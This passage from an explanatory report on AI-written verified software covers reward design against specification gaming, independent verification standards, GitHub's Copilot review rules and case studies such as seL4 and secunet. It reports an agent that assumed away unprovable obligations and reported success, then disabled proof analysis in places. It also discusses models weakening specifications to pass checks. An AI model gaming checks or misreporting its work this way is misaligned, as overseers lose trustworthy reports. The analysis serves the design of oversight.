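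This reverses the result in the earlier example, where training favoured the one attempt in eight that weakened the specification over an honest near miss. If the near miss now earns 0.67 and the other seven attempts earn 0, the near miss scores about +2.6 relative to the group and the attempt that weakened the specification scores about −0.4. Altering the specification still earns more than submitting nothing, but an honest program that doesn't compile also earns 0, so the model never gains by cheating instead of making an honest attempt.

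Ma and colleagues report these results for their largest model, which has 35 billion parameters, on tasks not used in training. A task counts as solved only if the answer passes both the verifier and the audit.

| Held-out tasks | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench, code and proof | 66.1% | 93.5% |
| DafnyBench, annotations only | 67.4% | 76.7% |
| SWE-Proof, code and proof | 56.3% | 100% |
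| SWE-Proof, annotations only | 3.1% | 68.8% |
| HumanEval-Verus, code and proof | 17.2% | 36.6% |

The HumanEval-Verus result is the most encouraging sign of general skill, because training included neither Rust nor Verus. The numbers are probably slightly too high, since Ma and colleagues chose each run's best checkpoint by its score on the held-out tasks.

A model trained with a plain pass-or-fail reward solved 71.0% of the DafnyBench code tasks, compared with 93.5% for the model trained with the graded score. Both training runs rejected unsound submissions, so the difference comes from partial credit and not from the audit. The results show that a model can learn a great deal while the specification stays fixed, but not how much cheating the audit prevented.

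### One line from people, 13 million from AI

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive integers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Between 7 and 17 August 2026, a team of Claude agents at the AI company Anthropic translated a version of that proof into Lean, and Anthropic released the result in September. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that people sometimes commented on priorities, but the only mathematics or Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the goal. The agents wrote 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of Lean. That is more than five times the size of Mathlib, the community's main library of formal mathematics, according to Anthropic's announcement, *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*.

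Hardly anyone will read 13 million lines, so confidence in the result depends on the statement and the checking. The agents' platform checked each theorem separately and assumed the statements that theorem relied on. Anthropic's team therefore recompiled everything from source, then built it as a single project set to fail if the final theorem needed anything beyond Lean's three standard axioms. Comparator confirmed that the proved statement matched a reference file that imports only Mathlib. The checker nanoda accepted every declaration, which is reassuring so soon after the Collatz bug.

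The build also derives Mathlib's own statement of the theorem from Anthropic's, so a sceptic can rely on the statement the Mathlib community maintains and doesn't need to trust Anthropic's wording. Rute had suggested the same approach in 2025 for theorems that are easy to state. Someone independently writes the statement again, then uses the existing proof to prove the new version.

Most of this is Anthropic's own account, but Kevin Buzzard compiled the code and ran Comparator himself, with access to a large machine that Anthropic provided. Buzzard is a mathematician at Imperial College London who leads a separate project to formalise the theorem, and he reports in *FLT* (2026), on his blog Xena, that "it checks out". He adds that the new argument covers only prime exponents from 17 upwards, and that an earlier formalisation covers the smaller ones. Without the fixed statement, the agents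 could have chosen to prove only the cases from 17 upwards, which would have been a valid proof of something very close to Fermat's Last Theorem.

The agents wrote all the intermediate statements, and some of these were false at first or narrower than their names suggest. The project's documentation warns against citing its versions of several famous theorems as the general results. None of this weakens the final theorem, whose statement doesn't use the agents' definitions. A false intermediate statement can't be proved, and the next step fails if the statement it relies on is too weak.

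In software, too, an owner can fix the specification of the outermost method and let an AI system write specifications for the helper methods it calls. Dafny checks the outer method using only the helpers' specifications, so if one of those is too weak, the outer proof fails. People would then have far less to write and review. This approach works only if the owner also controls every definition the outer specification uses.

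Fermat's Last Theorem is close to the best case for keeping the specification fixed while AI writes the rest. Its statement fits on one line, and mathematicians have agreed on its meaning for centuries. Few programs have a specification that short and widely agreed on, as the long specifications in SWE-Proof suggest.

### When the fixed specification is wrong

Keeping a specification fixed also preserves its mistakes. Rute expects that challenges will often contain errors, and Comparator can't detect them because it uses the challenge as its standard. Tan's cowbell program returned zero and still satisfied its specification, which nobody had altered.

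A correct specification can also leave out part of the job. Ma and colleagues asked an AI for a patch to real software, together with a verified program that models the fix. The fixed specification covered only the model. Before training, 76.1% of the programs verified, but only 59.6% of the patches passed the project's own tests, so in at least 16% of cases a verified program came with a patch that failed those tests.

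Owners may want an AI system to write the challenge as well. Rute wanted a tool that could extract a short challenge from a long AI-written proof, so that a person would only have to check the short file. Böving called generating challenges from an untrusted source "an easy trap". Rute's plan is sound if a person reads the extracted file and all its definitions, and that person then becomes the specification owner. If nobody reads the file, Comparator confirms only that the AI system proved a statement the system itself selected.

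Sometimes the implementer is the first to notice that a specification is wrong, and a good workflow lets it report this. In the simplest arrangement, the AI system writes its proposed change and its reasons in a separate file, and only the owner can edit the real specification. The checker then rechecks every affected proof against the new version.

The owner should ask for evidence that doesn't depend on trusting the AI system. If the owner of `Maximum` forgot to exclude the empty list, the system can prove in Lean that no program can meet the specification. If a clause can be satisfied but is unwanted, the system can usually show the problem with a specific input and the output that the clause requires. One of the Fermat agents approved a false lemma because of a general argument, and another found the counterexample by working out a specific case.

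Those agents also show that revision can be quick. On the ninth day they found a false statement in one branch of the proof, corrected it and finished the branch in under three hours, with other agents as reviewers. But they were revising intermediate statements, where a bad change would have made a later step fail. A change to the outermost specification has no such safeguard. If the owner drops a postcondition or tightens a precondition, the old proof still holds, and there is no verified caller whose proof might fail. Adding a postcondition is safer in this respect, because the implementer has to prove it. Owners should therefore be most careful with proposals to weaken the specification, especially from a system that is rewarded for finishing the task.

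## Independent verification and separation of duties in engineering

An owner who decides whether to accept a weaker specification may want the project finished as badly as anyone. Engineers have dealt with this problem in people for decades, and one of their main remedies is organisational independence, which means that whoever checks the work doesn't report to the people who produced it or depend on them for money.

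A second opinion from a colleague is a weaker check than independent review. The developer chooses the colleague, decides which files to show, and can ignore the advice. An independent reviewer chooses what to examine and reports to someone who can stop the release. The colleague may be the better engineer and may find more mistakes, but independence matters when a finding is unwelcome.

In engineering standards, "verification" means checking whether a product conforms to its requirements, by review, analysis, testing or proof. "Validation" means checking whether it satisfies its intended use. By these definitions, a machine-checked proof is very thorough verification, but deciding whether a specification is faithful is part of validation. Independent verification and validation (IV&V) covers both.

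### Three kinds of independence

The engineering association IEEE (2005) divides independence into three kinds in an annex to its standard 1012. (The annex is explanatory and not binding, and IEEE (2025) is the current edition of the standard.)

Technical independence means that the reviewers took no part in development and form their own understanding of the problem, so they may notice subtle errors that people close to the solution overlook. They use their own analysis tools where they can, and they test any shared tool for faults that might hide errors in the software.

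Managerial independence means a separate organisation is responsible for the checking. It decides which parts to examine, and how and when. It sends its findings to the developers and to the programme's managers at the same time, and the developers have no say over what it reports.

Financial independence means that someone outside the development organisation controls the reviewers' budget, so the developers can't end an awkward investigation by diverting its funds.

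Few projects have all three in full. IEEE describes five common forms:

| Form | Who does the checking | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | A separate organisation | rigorous | rigorous | rigorous |
| Modified | An organisation that the lead contractor selects and that reports to it | rigorous | conditional | rigorous |
| Integrated | A separate organisation working side by side with the developers | conditional | rigorous | rigorous |
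| Internal | The developer's own staff, preferably not those who wrote the software | conditional | conditional | conditional |
| Embedded | The developer's own staff, focusing on whether colleagues follow procedures | minimal | minimal | minimal |

Regulations generally require the classical form where a failure could kill people or end the whole mission. In the internal form, reviewers have the advantage of already knowing the system, but they may share the assumptions that led the developers to miss an error. Peer pressure may also make them less aggressive, and a late project may take their budget.

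The annex exempts off-the-shelf tools from testing if they have a long history of use. This exemption seems too broad for proof checkers, because Lean's kernel had been in use for years when the Collatz bug was discovered. Running a second, independently written kernel such as nanoda comes closer to the goal of technical independence.

### What the safety standards require

NASA has some of the strictest rules for independent verification and validation (IV&V). *SWE-141*, a requirement in its software engineering handbook, makes IV&V compulsory for human spaceflight, for projects that cost more than $1 billion over their lifetime, and for some cheaper missions with important payloads. The reviewing organisation can't be part of a company associated with the developer, and even a perceived conflict of interest rules it out. The reviewers start work no later than the review of the system's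 requirements and check those requirements against the mission's objectives, so they examine the specification as well as the software.

NASA's own facility normally performs independent verification and validation (IV&V). If the central budget can't cover a qualifying project, the project must pay for IV&V itself or obtain a waiver. A waiver removes the review, and a review that the project pays for is harder to keep financially independent.

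In civil aviation the main document is DO-178C, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts as a way to show that airborne software is fit for use. It assigns software a level from A to E according to the worst effect that a failure could have on the aircraft. Each level has a list of objectives, some of which the applicant must meet "with independence". The FAA's *AC 20-115D* (2017) tells applicants to satisfy every objective for their level. Rapita Systems, which sells tools for this work, counts them as follows:

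| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | With independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 33 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 21 |
| C | Major | 62 | 8 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 5 |
| E | None | 0 | 0 |

"With independence" means much less in DO-178C than at NASA. According to LDRA's *Safety Assurance Through Independent Verification*, a paper from another tool vendor, the standard's official commentary calls for a different person or a suitable tool, but not a different company or reporting line. The aim is to stop a single misinterpretation from affecting both the design and its verification, so having someone else check the work matters more than who employs them.

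A rule in DO-178C is a close precedent for having someone other than the implementer write the specification. Where independence is required, the person who writes the code must not also write the tests based on its low-level requirements. Each test specifies the right output for a particular input, so the rule stops programmers from writing part of the specification their own code is checked against. They may still write tests for the high-level requirements, because developing those requirements is generally more collaborative.

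The avionics rules also depend on system requirements that they don't check. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018) reconstructs the argument implicit in DO-178C and observes that it places "foundational reliance" on these requirements, which come from outside the software process. If a requirement is wrong, an independent tester working from it will confirm the wrong behaviour. LDRA describes a similar problem with code generated from a model. When the modelling tools also do the checking, the code can match the model while both are wrong about the real world, perhaps with a sign reversed. LDRA advises verifying the code against the requirements as well, and the same advice fits a program proved against an AI-written specification.

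ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, defines levels of independence for checking work. In the summary by the automotive site 42how, a check at level I0 is only advisable, but whoever does it must be a different person. I1 requires a check by a different person, and I2 requires someone from a different team who doesn't report to the same direct supervisor. I3 requires a different department or organisation, with its own management, resources and authority over release. Stricter levels apply to more dangerous functions. According to the *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, a German industry association, the independence of the safety assessment depends on the function's automotive safety integrity level.

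Developers of airborne software can also use a tool in place of an independent person if the tool is first qualified, which means someone has shown that it can be trusted for that job. *Independence Meaning for DO-330/ED-215 Annex A Table T-0 Objective 5* (Forum for Aeronautical Software, 2024) explains that at the two strictest qualification levels, the people who write the cases for checking a tool should not be the people who developed it. A proof checker is a good candidate for qualification because it has one narrow job. A language model acting as a reviewer would be much harder to qualify because its verdict can change with the wording of the prompt.

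### Separation of duties

Security and finance use a related rule, separation of duties, for a different purpose. It splits a sensitive action so that no one can complete it alone. For example, a clerk who adds a new supplier to a company's accounts can't also approve payments to it, because someone with both powers could invent a supplier and pay it.

Control AC-5 in SP 800-53, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's catalogue of security controls, sets out the general form of separation of duties. An organisation identifies and documents the duties it needs to separate, and defines access rights to support the separation. This is meant to reduce the risk that someone acting alone will abuse legitimate access. For instance, the people who administer access rights should not also administer the audit records.

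Separation of duties works even if the second person has no special insight. A manager who approves payments may know less about suppliers than the clerk does, but the clerk still can't commit fraud alone. Independent verification and validation (IV&V) depends much more on the reviewer's skill, because a reviewer's independence doesn't help if they miss the error.

Fixing the specification separates duties in this sense, because the system that writes the code and proof can't change its own target. AC-5's rule about audit records also applies. An AI system that can propose changes to a specification shouldn't be able to edit the history of those changes, because the owner needs that history to see how the specification became weaker.

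### Who can approve AI-written code

GitHub, a service for storing and reviewing code, applies a version of this rule to its coding agent, Copilot. When a developer assigns Copilot a task, Copilot opens a pull request, a proposed set of changes that people can review before merging them into the project. Many projects require a certain number of approvals before a merge. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, approval from the developer who assigned the task doesn't count toward that number, so somebody else has to approve.

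An earlier version of the rule, in GitHub's *Reviewing a pull request created by Copilot*, didn't let the requester approve the pull request at all. In both versions, GitHub treats the requester roughly as a co-author. Otherwise, because Copilot is formally the author, the requester could direct the work and then be its only reviewer. Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot coding agent tasks* gives the purpose as ensuring "an independent review before merge".

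In ISO 26262's terms, the rule achieves independence level I1, which means the second person can share the requester's manager, budget and deadline. The rule has no effect in a project that doesn't require approvals.

GitHub relaxed two related controls in 2026. Under one of them, GitHub treats Copilot like an outside contributor, so a person must approve automated workflows, such as those that run tests, before they run on Copilot's changes. This is because workflows may have access to passwords and other secrets. In March, GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) announced that administrators could drop this step to get faster feedback.

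The second change lets Copilot's approval of a pull request count toward the required number, as GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced in September. The feature is in preview and off by default, and any new commit cancels Copilot's approval, as it would a person's. A team that turns it on should find out whether Copilot can approve changes that Copilot wrote. If it can, a project that requires one approval could accept AI-written code without a counted approval from any person.

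Counting approvals is not enough for verified software. One pull request can change the code, the proof and the specification together, and a reviewer who concentrates on the code may approve it without noticing that a postcondition has been removed. The specification's owner should therefore have to approve any changes to it separately. The workflow that runs the verifier needs the same protection, because an agent that can edit it can turn off the check.

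### Hard cases

None of these rules was written with two copies of the same model in mind. Suppose one copy writes the specification for the request about the "biggest" move in a list of price changes, and another writes the code and proof. Neither sees the other's work, and the second can't edit the specification.

Having one copy of a model write the specification and another write the code and proof is a sound separation of duties, because the second copy can't delete a postcondition. It doesn't matter for this purpose that the copies are identical, but it does make their technical independence poor. Neither copy took part in the other's work, which satisfies the letter of IEEE's definition, but the definition is meant to secure a fresh viewpoint, and two copies are quite likely to interpret "biggest" the same way. Managerial and financial independence depend on the people running the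 copies. If the development team writes both prompts and can discard a specification it finds too demanding, the arrangement is at best the internal form in IEEE's table.

Two models from one company may make somewhat different mistakes, though how different would have to be measured. But organisational independence depends on the company's role. A bank that uses both models to build its own software can treat them as tools from one supplier and focus on which of its staff control each one. If the AI company is writing software for itself, its second model does not meet NASA's test for independence, which excludes any company associated with the developer.

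Training can undermine the separation between a model that writes specifications and one that writes the code and proof, even when the two have different weights. If the company trains them together and rewards both whenever the proof verifies, the first model will tend to write specifications that are easier to satisfy. *Re:Form* observed the same failure in a single model.

The third case is one person who prompts both the specification agent and the coding agent. GitHub's rule would disregard that person's approval of the code. But they can legitimately own the specification if they know what the software should do and read the formal specification carefully. This arrangement protects well against failures by the AI but poorly against failures by the person. If the person misunderstands the client, both agents will work from that misunderstanding. And if the coding agent reports that a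 clause is too hard, the same person can drop the clause to get the work moving. A second person should therefore compare the specification with the client's request. Reviewing only the code, as an ordinary pull request encourages, would miss both problems.

Suppose a contractor from another company has never seen the code and earns a bonus if the software ships by 1 June. On 30 May she discovers that a precondition excludes input that real customers send. She is technically independent and may well report the problem, but doing so will cost her the bonus. If she were also financially independent, the project wouldn't have to rely on her willingness to lose money.

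A National Academies review of the Space Shuttle's software recommended more independent verification and validation (IV&V) when errors would have serious consequences, changes are large and deadlines are critical. It added that deadlines and tight budgets can push managers to cut IV&V instead, so it is most likely to be cut when a project needs it most.

Rewards in training can bias a reviewing model much as a bonus can bias a human reviewer. If training rewards the model more when a task closes, it will tend to approve. Rewarding it for every defect it reports would produce false alarms. A better scheme rewards it only for defects that somebody else can confirm, much as Specula had to reproduce its suspected bugs in the real software.

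### What independent verification finds and costs

Engineering relies heavily on these rules, but evidence that they work is limited. Graydon and Holloway note in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* that software in industries such as aviation has a good safety record, but that little is known about whether the standards "work", or even what that would mean. The safety record alone doesn't show that they work, because cautious design, experienced staff and extensive testing could also explain it.

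NASA argues for independent verification and validation (IV&V) from its own experience. Its handbook reports that problems in the Space Shuttle and the International Space Station came to light well into operations, despite the agency's best engineers, and that new tools and perspectives uncover issues with potentially severe consequences. There was no comparison project, so this account can't separate the effect of independence from that of looking again with better tools. NASA also blames the 1999 loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter largely on software-related problems and a lack of comprehensive independent validation. That is a plausible explanation of one failure in hindsight, but it can't show how many failures IV&V prevents.

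Some specialists are more definite about the need for independence. Arthur and Nance (2000) subtitled their paper *Verification and Validation Without Independence* "A Recipe for Failure." Their abstract also mentions conference sessions on how little the simulation community seemed to use independent review, so evidently not all practitioners were persuaded.

Counting the errors that reviewers find doesn't resolve this. One measure that IEEE suggests is the share of all known errors that the reviewers found. If reviewers find 20 errors and developers find 80, the reviewers' share is 20%. If careless developers had found only 20, the reviewers' share would be 50%, even though they found the same 20 errors. IEEE acknowledges that a high share may mean good reviewers, poor developers or both.

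The cost is just as hard to estimate, though the exemptions in the standards suggest it is substantial. IEEE lets reviewers share the developers' simulator when a separate one would be too expensive, and NASA grants waivers when it can't afford to cover every project that qualifies.

AI could make better evidence about separation affordable. Nobody builds the same spacecraft several times to compare methods of review, but a research team can give the same 200 requests to a single AI system and to a separated pair, using the same model and computing budget for both. People who don't know which arrangement produced each specification could then judge whether it is faithful to the request. The experiment would measure how many bad specifications separation prevents and how much time and money it adds. The judges' time would probably be the largest expense.

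### Rules written for people

One could reasonably object that rules built around budgets, managers and peer pressure have little to do with language models, because these are human concerns. A model doesn't worry about its career or want to please the colleague whose code it is reading. On this view, engineers use the terms of independent verification and validation (IV&V) for AI because they are familiar.

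Some rules for organisational independence have to change when they are applied to AI. Putting two copies of a model in different "departments" achieves nothing, and a rule against sharing a supervisor has to become a rule about who writes the prompts and who can overrule the result. But the need for independence has never depended on bad motives. DO-178C separates test authors from programmers because an honest person can misread a requirement, and a model can misread it too. Where the rules do concern motives, training and repeated selection can have the same effect on a model as motives have on a person.

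Human rules for separating duties apply least well to AI systems when the risk is collusion. Two clerks who want to steal have to find each other, agree on a plan and trust each other to keep quiet, and separation of duties works largely because this is difficult and risky. Two copies of a model can arrive at the same shortcut without communicating. Access rights still stop the implementer from changing the specification, but a second AI system's approval of a change adds less protection than a second person's approval.

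Other parts of independence are easier to achieve with AI models. A team can start a new copy of a model that has seen only the client's request, while a human reviewer who sat through the design meetings can't forget the developers' explanations. Reviewing every revision afresh would exhaust a human department but may cost little with a model. Software can also control who reads and writes each file more reliably than instructions to staff can.

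Responsibility doesn't transfer to an AI model. An organisation can discipline a reviewer who approves a dangerous specification, or revoke their authority to sign, which gives reviewers a reason to read carefully. A model faces no such consequences. Even when one AI system drafts the specification and another reviews it, the specification owner should be a named person, or a team with a named person in charge, who can refuse to release the software.

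## How verification teams divide the work

The named owner of a specification can correct a fault in it only if somebody notices and reports it. In human teams, that person is often the proof engineer, whose job is to get the verifier to accept the code. The owner decides what the program must do, settles ambiguous cases and approves changes. The proof engineer finds loop invariants, breaks hard obligations into easier lemmas and works out why a proof has failed.

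The cause of a failed proof determines who has to act. The implementer fixes faulty code. The proof engineer supplies a missing invariant, or gives the solver more help if it ran out of time. If the specification requires something that nobody wants or that no program can do, its owner has to change it. A failed proof seldom shows its cause, so whoever diagnoses it has a lot of influence over what the software ends up guaranteeing.

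### seL4: one team for the specification and the proof

Two teams built the seL4 kernel, one of operating-system developers and one of specialists in formal proof. Zhang, Klein and colleagues describe how the teams divided the work in *Simulation Modeling of a Large-Scale Formal Verification Process*. The developers wrote a prototype in the programming language Haskell, and a tool translated it into the proof assistant Isabelle, where it served as a precise design. The proof team used the prototype to write the abstract specification, which describes what each system call does but not how the kernel does it. They then proved that the design was a refinement of this specification. Meanwhile, the developers rewrote the prototype by hand in C, and the proof team proved that the C code implemented the design.

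The people who wrote the seL4 proof also wrote the specification, and could have made the proof easier by writing a weaker specification. *Successes in Deployed Verified Software (and Insights on Key Social Factors)* (Andronick, 2019) reports that the group later proved that seL4 enforces security properties such as integrity. This gave some protection, because those proofs would have failed if the specification had been too weak to imply the properties, although it could still have been too weak in other respects.

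The seL4 kernel's specification took much less work than its code or proof. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, report that the specification took about four person-months, the prototype and C code 2.2 person-years, and the proof about 20 person-years. Nine of those 20 person-years went into general tools and libraries, and they estimated that a similar proof for a new kernel would take six.

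But the specification changed a great deal during the proof. Comparing it with the design led to some 300 changes in the specification and 200 in the design. About half of these changes related to bugs, and the rest made the proof easier. NICTA (2009), the research institute where the teams worked, counted about 460 bugs in the whole project. About 150 of them, nearly a third, were in the specification, which was supposed to define correct behaviour.

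When the specification and the design disagreed, either the proof team reworked the specification or the developers reworked the prototype, depending on which was at fault. Sometimes the specification had to be changed to match the code. The C code limited the size of certain identifiers, for instance, and the team added 34 restrictions of this kind to the specifications so that users could see them. These restrictions weakened the guarantee, but hiding them would have been worse.

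CSIRO's *In Lockstep*, a kernel developer's account of the group's later work, shows how informal this process could be. The proof engineers study new code, question the developers about it, and draft invariants. They then go back and ask whether the invariants describe what the developers meant. The developers rarely refuse to change the code unless the change would slow the kernel too much.

Rafal Kolanski, a proof engineer, once asked the developer to hide some debugging code from the verified build because a deadline left no time to verify it. The developer found a way to do this without breaking the feature. The proof covered less than it could have for the sake of convenience, but someone responsible for the code knew about the omission and agreed to it.

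Changes also pass from developers to proof engineers, and the effort of re-verifying them can be hard to predict. Klein and colleagues added a system call that took a day to design and implement and less than a week to prove. Another feature, which affected less than 5% of the code, took about a person-year to re-verify because it broke assumptions used throughout the proof. Andronick explains that when a change breaks the proofs, the group assigns a team to repair them and doesn't integrate the change until the proofs pass. An owner should therefore ask the proof engineers how much work a new feature would take before promising it.

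Andronick argues strongly for a single, closely integrated team, ideally on one floor and sharing a coffee machine. She thinks trouble starts when one group simply hands work over to another. This is mainly an argument for frequent conversation, so a team can follow it and still have a separate specification owner. For example, a proof engineer can discuss a postcondition with its owner every day without having permission to delete it.

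### Amazon: developers take over the specification

At the start of Amazon's project on AWS C Common, a C library of basic data structures and other routines, specialists wrote the specifications, but by the end developers were writing many of their own (Chong, Cook and colleagues, 2020, *Code-Level Model Checking in the Software Development Workflow*).

The team used CBMC, a bounded model checker, which checks every possible run of a function up to a set number of loop repetitions. CBMC finds the proof automatically, so the proof engineer's main task is to write a harness, a short program much like a unit test. The harness creates arbitrary inputs, states what the function may assume about them, calls the function and checks the result. If the assumptions are too strong, CBMC skips some inputs that real callers will send.

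The verification team started with the simplest conditions it could think of and refined them until the developers accepted them. The developers argued at length about one condition. Some thought the data pointer of a zero-length array was irrelevant, while others insisted that an unallocated one had to be null. The answer depended on what the developers wanted the library to promise, which skill at proof could not determine. Writing the condition as a single C function at least gave them one text to agree on.

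CBMC sometimes reported arithmetic overflows that the developers had relied on deliberately. Similarly, the verification team asked the developers to confirm that each overflow was intentional before suppressing the report, and annotated 13 overflows after doing so. Confirming this also led the developers to reconsider whether the overflow was safe.

One full-time verification engineer and two interns specified and verified 171 entry points (functions that other code can call) in 24 weeks. They found 83 issues and wrote the fixes themselves, and the developers accepted every fix. The proofs covered memory safety and some related errors, much less than seL4's proof of full functional behaviour.

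By August 2019 the developers had added 89 contracts (preconditions and postconditions) to their own functions. The contracts are written in C and also run as checks during ordinary tests, so a test can expose a real caller that violates a precondition. These checks revealed inconsistent test cases in another Amazon library. Ordinary tests wouldn't check a precondition that exists only in a proof harness.

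Chong and colleagues wanted developers to write specifications because a separate team has to reconstruct what the author of the code already knows. *Verifying Verified Code* (2021), a study that adapted Amazon's proofs to two other tools, reports that developers "adopt, own, extend" the specifications. In *Model Checking Memory Safety of Industrial Code*, a talk on Amazon's work, Tuttle reports more than 20 developers writing memory-safety proofs, with over 800 proofs between them.

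This arrangement can put the specification, code and proof harness in one person's hands. The risk is smaller for memory safety than for other properties, because CBMC generates many of the checks automatically. But people still write the assumptions and any additional properties, and they make mistakes. *Small Harnesses, Default Checks, Limited Coverage* (Kolyakov, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,005 verification artifacts, mostly written by people, from 24 projects that included AWS C Common. It found errors in the stated properties of 35 harnesses across ten projects, fewer than 2% of the artifacts. The true number could be higher, because a language model did most of the searching and people reviewed only the cases it flagged.

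### secunet: agents write all three

At the German security company secunet, AI agents wrote the specification as well as the code and proof. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) describes a collection of security software in SPARK that includes encryption, internet protocols and a messaging client. He switched from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, mainly to reduce costs.

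The agent started from a request in ordinary language or from a published standard. It wrote tests, contracts, code and proof annotations, then ran the tests and SPARK's verifier, GNATprove, and revised its work until both passed. A human supervisor chose the overall direction, watched for attempts to game the checks and decided when the agent needed a different tool. The supervisor reviewed the contracts but wrote no code, contracts or proof steps.

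GNATprove proved 49,280 obligations, of which 44,241 belong to software written by agents and 5,039 to a hash map whose code and contracts people wrote. For many modules, including all the post-quantum encryption schemes, the proofs show only that the code avoids run-time errors such as overflow and out-of-bounds reads. GNATprove generates those obligations from the rules of the language, so a program can satisfy all of them and still compute the wrong answer.

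The agent's most obvious evasion was in the first version of ML-KEM, a post-quantum method for agreeing on a secret key. It couldn't prove some of the obligations, so it assumed them with SPARK's `pragma Assume` statement and reported success. A human reviewer caught this. The agent's instructions now forbid using the statement to dismiss an obligation caused by weak code or contracts, but the agent later switched off SPARK's analysis in many places, which excluded that code from proof.

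Philipp relies on the instructions and human review to prevent this because some code, such as network socket handling, has to be excluded. The supervisor could still keep a short list of permitted exclusions and have the checker reject all others. Kolanski also wanted an exclusion at seL4, but he asked the kernel developer first, whereas the agent left a reviewer to discover what it had excluded.

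Other defects passed verification even though the agent had not tried to evade it. FrodoKEM, another post-quantum scheme, comes in several sizes, and its encoder has to pack a different number of message bits into each coefficient for each size. The agent always used two. Every proof obligation passed, and so did the test vectors for the smallest size, where two is correct. Known-answer tests, which compare a program's output with published results, exposed the mistake at the larger sizes.

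Philipp describes this as a correct proof of a wrong specification, though it may be more accurate to call the relevant specification missing. The FrodoKEM proofs covered only run-time errors, so they didn't require a contract specifying how many bits the encoder should use.

The SSH software had a similar gap. SSH, a protocol for secure remote login, derives its encryption keys by hashing four items in a fixed order:

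HASH(K ‖ H ‖ X ‖ session_id)

Here K is the shared secret, H is a hash of the opening exchange and X is a letter that identifies the key. The agent swapped H and X. GNATprove accepted every proof obligation, and the opening handshake appeared to work because it depends on H and not on the derived keys. The first encrypted packet then failed against OpenSSH, which was written independently. A test between two copies of the agent's software would probably have passed, because both would have derived the same wrong keys.

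A contract written by the same agent might have contained the same swap. Philipp proposes that standards bodies publish formal specifications alongside their prose. The body that decided the order of the fields would then also be responsible for specifying that order formally, and a swapped field would cause the proof to fail.

The hash map is the closest the project came to that arrangement. People wrote its contracts, and GNATprove proved that the code behaves like an abstract table of keys and values. Philipp calls the separation complete in this case, and indeed no agent chose what counted as correct. But people wrote the code too, so the hash map doesn't test whether an agent could implement contracts it didn't help write.

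The hash map's contracts also seem to have been much stronger than the SSH software's. The hash map has about 2.8 obligations per line of code, compared with about 0.3 for the SSH software. The comparison is rough because loops and proof annotations also create obligations, but proving what a program computes should create many more obligations than proving that it won't crash.

### The claimed saving

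Philipp estimates, from FrodoKEM alone, that the agents cut the human time needed for verification by a factor of 20 to 40. A junior SPARK developer needed about six weeks, or 240 hours, to write a comparable version and prove it free of run-time errors. The agent's version needed roughly six hours of supervision, which gives the factor of 40. Including time for review and for building the agent's instruction file lowers the factor to about 20.

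Philipp calls this single comparison illustrative only. An experienced developer might have needed much less than six weeks, and the proof missed the encoder defect. If an owner also had to write contracts for what FrodoKEM should compute, and someone had to prove them, the saving could be considerably smaller. Computing costs matter less, since API fees for FrodoKEM, ML-KEM and the SSH prototype totaled about 150 euros.

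The effort recorded in the different projects can't be compared directly either, because the proofs cover such different things:

| Project | Specification | Code | Proof | What the proof covers | Recorded effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 (Klein and colleagues) | proof team | kernel developers | proof team | full functional behaviour | 4 person-months for the specification, 2.2 person-years for the code, 20 person-years for the proof |
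| AWS C Common (Chong and colleagues) | verification team, later also developers | developers | verification team | mainly memory safety | 24 weeks for one engineer and two interns |
| FrodoKEM at secunet (Philipp) | AI | AI | AI | no run-time errors | about 6 hours of supervision |

### Whether AI can take the proof engineer's place

AI comes closest to replacing the proof engineer when the task is maintaining existing proofs. In *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI*, Ochem (2026) describes SPARK code that he had proved correct seven years earlier but that no longer passed with the latest prover. He expected the repair to take several days, but an agent finished it in about an hour with a few hints from him. This is a single example, and Ochem works for AdaCore, which sells SPARK tools. Still, the result is believable because the contracts and much of the reasoning were already in the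 code, so the agent didn't have to decide what the program was for.

New software requires more judgement, as seL4's 300 specification changes suggest. When GNATprove can't prove something, Philipp's agent classifies the cause as a real bug, a missing contract, a weak loop invariant, a missing frame condition (a statement of what a procedure leaves unchanged) or a limitation of the prover, but it has no category for a wrong contract.

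The agent's standard repairs include adjusting preconditions, so it can rewrite a faulty contract and carry on. The program's outer interface has no verified callers whose proofs would fail, so the owner learns about a change there only if a reviewer spots it. Philipp doesn't report how often the agents revised contracts after a failed proof, so the size of this problem is unknown.

AI agents can find faulty specifications, as those in Specula and the Fermat project did. Philipp's workflow has no rule for passing such a finding to someone with authority over the contract. Amazon's handling of intentional overflows is a good model, because the verification team suppressed nothing until the developers had ruled on it. The agent should also be able to give "the contract may be wrong" as a diagnosis.

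Questions can be useful even when no proof has failed. According to CSIRO, the proof engineers' questions made the kernel developers state decisions they had never made explicit. An agent that resolves an ambiguity by itself and then succeeds won't prompt that conversation, so it should report which preconditions it added and how it interpreted unclear passages, even when every proof passes.

The owner could receive many of these reports. The first stage of seL4's proof took eight person-years and produced about 300 specification changes. If AI did the same work 20 times faster and found the same problems, the owner would have three or four changes to consider every working day for about four months. At that rate, an owner might easily start approving them without much thought.

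About half of seL4's changes made the proof easier rather than fixing a bug, so an AI prover could reduce the load by trying harder before requesting such changes. In Philipp's project, for example, the automatic solvers couldn't handle one lemma in ML-KEM and another in AES, but the agent proved both in Isabelle, so nobody had to weaken the requirements.

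## Independent authors and the errors they share

At seL4, Amazon and secunet, people found mistakes in a specification when a proof or test failed, or when someone happened to ask a question. A more deliberate method is to have two authors write the specification separately from the same request, and then compare the results. Where the specifications differ, either an author has made a mistake or the request is unclear, and the owner can settle the matter before anyone writes code. How many mistakes this catches depends on how often both authors make the same one.

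### What a second author catches

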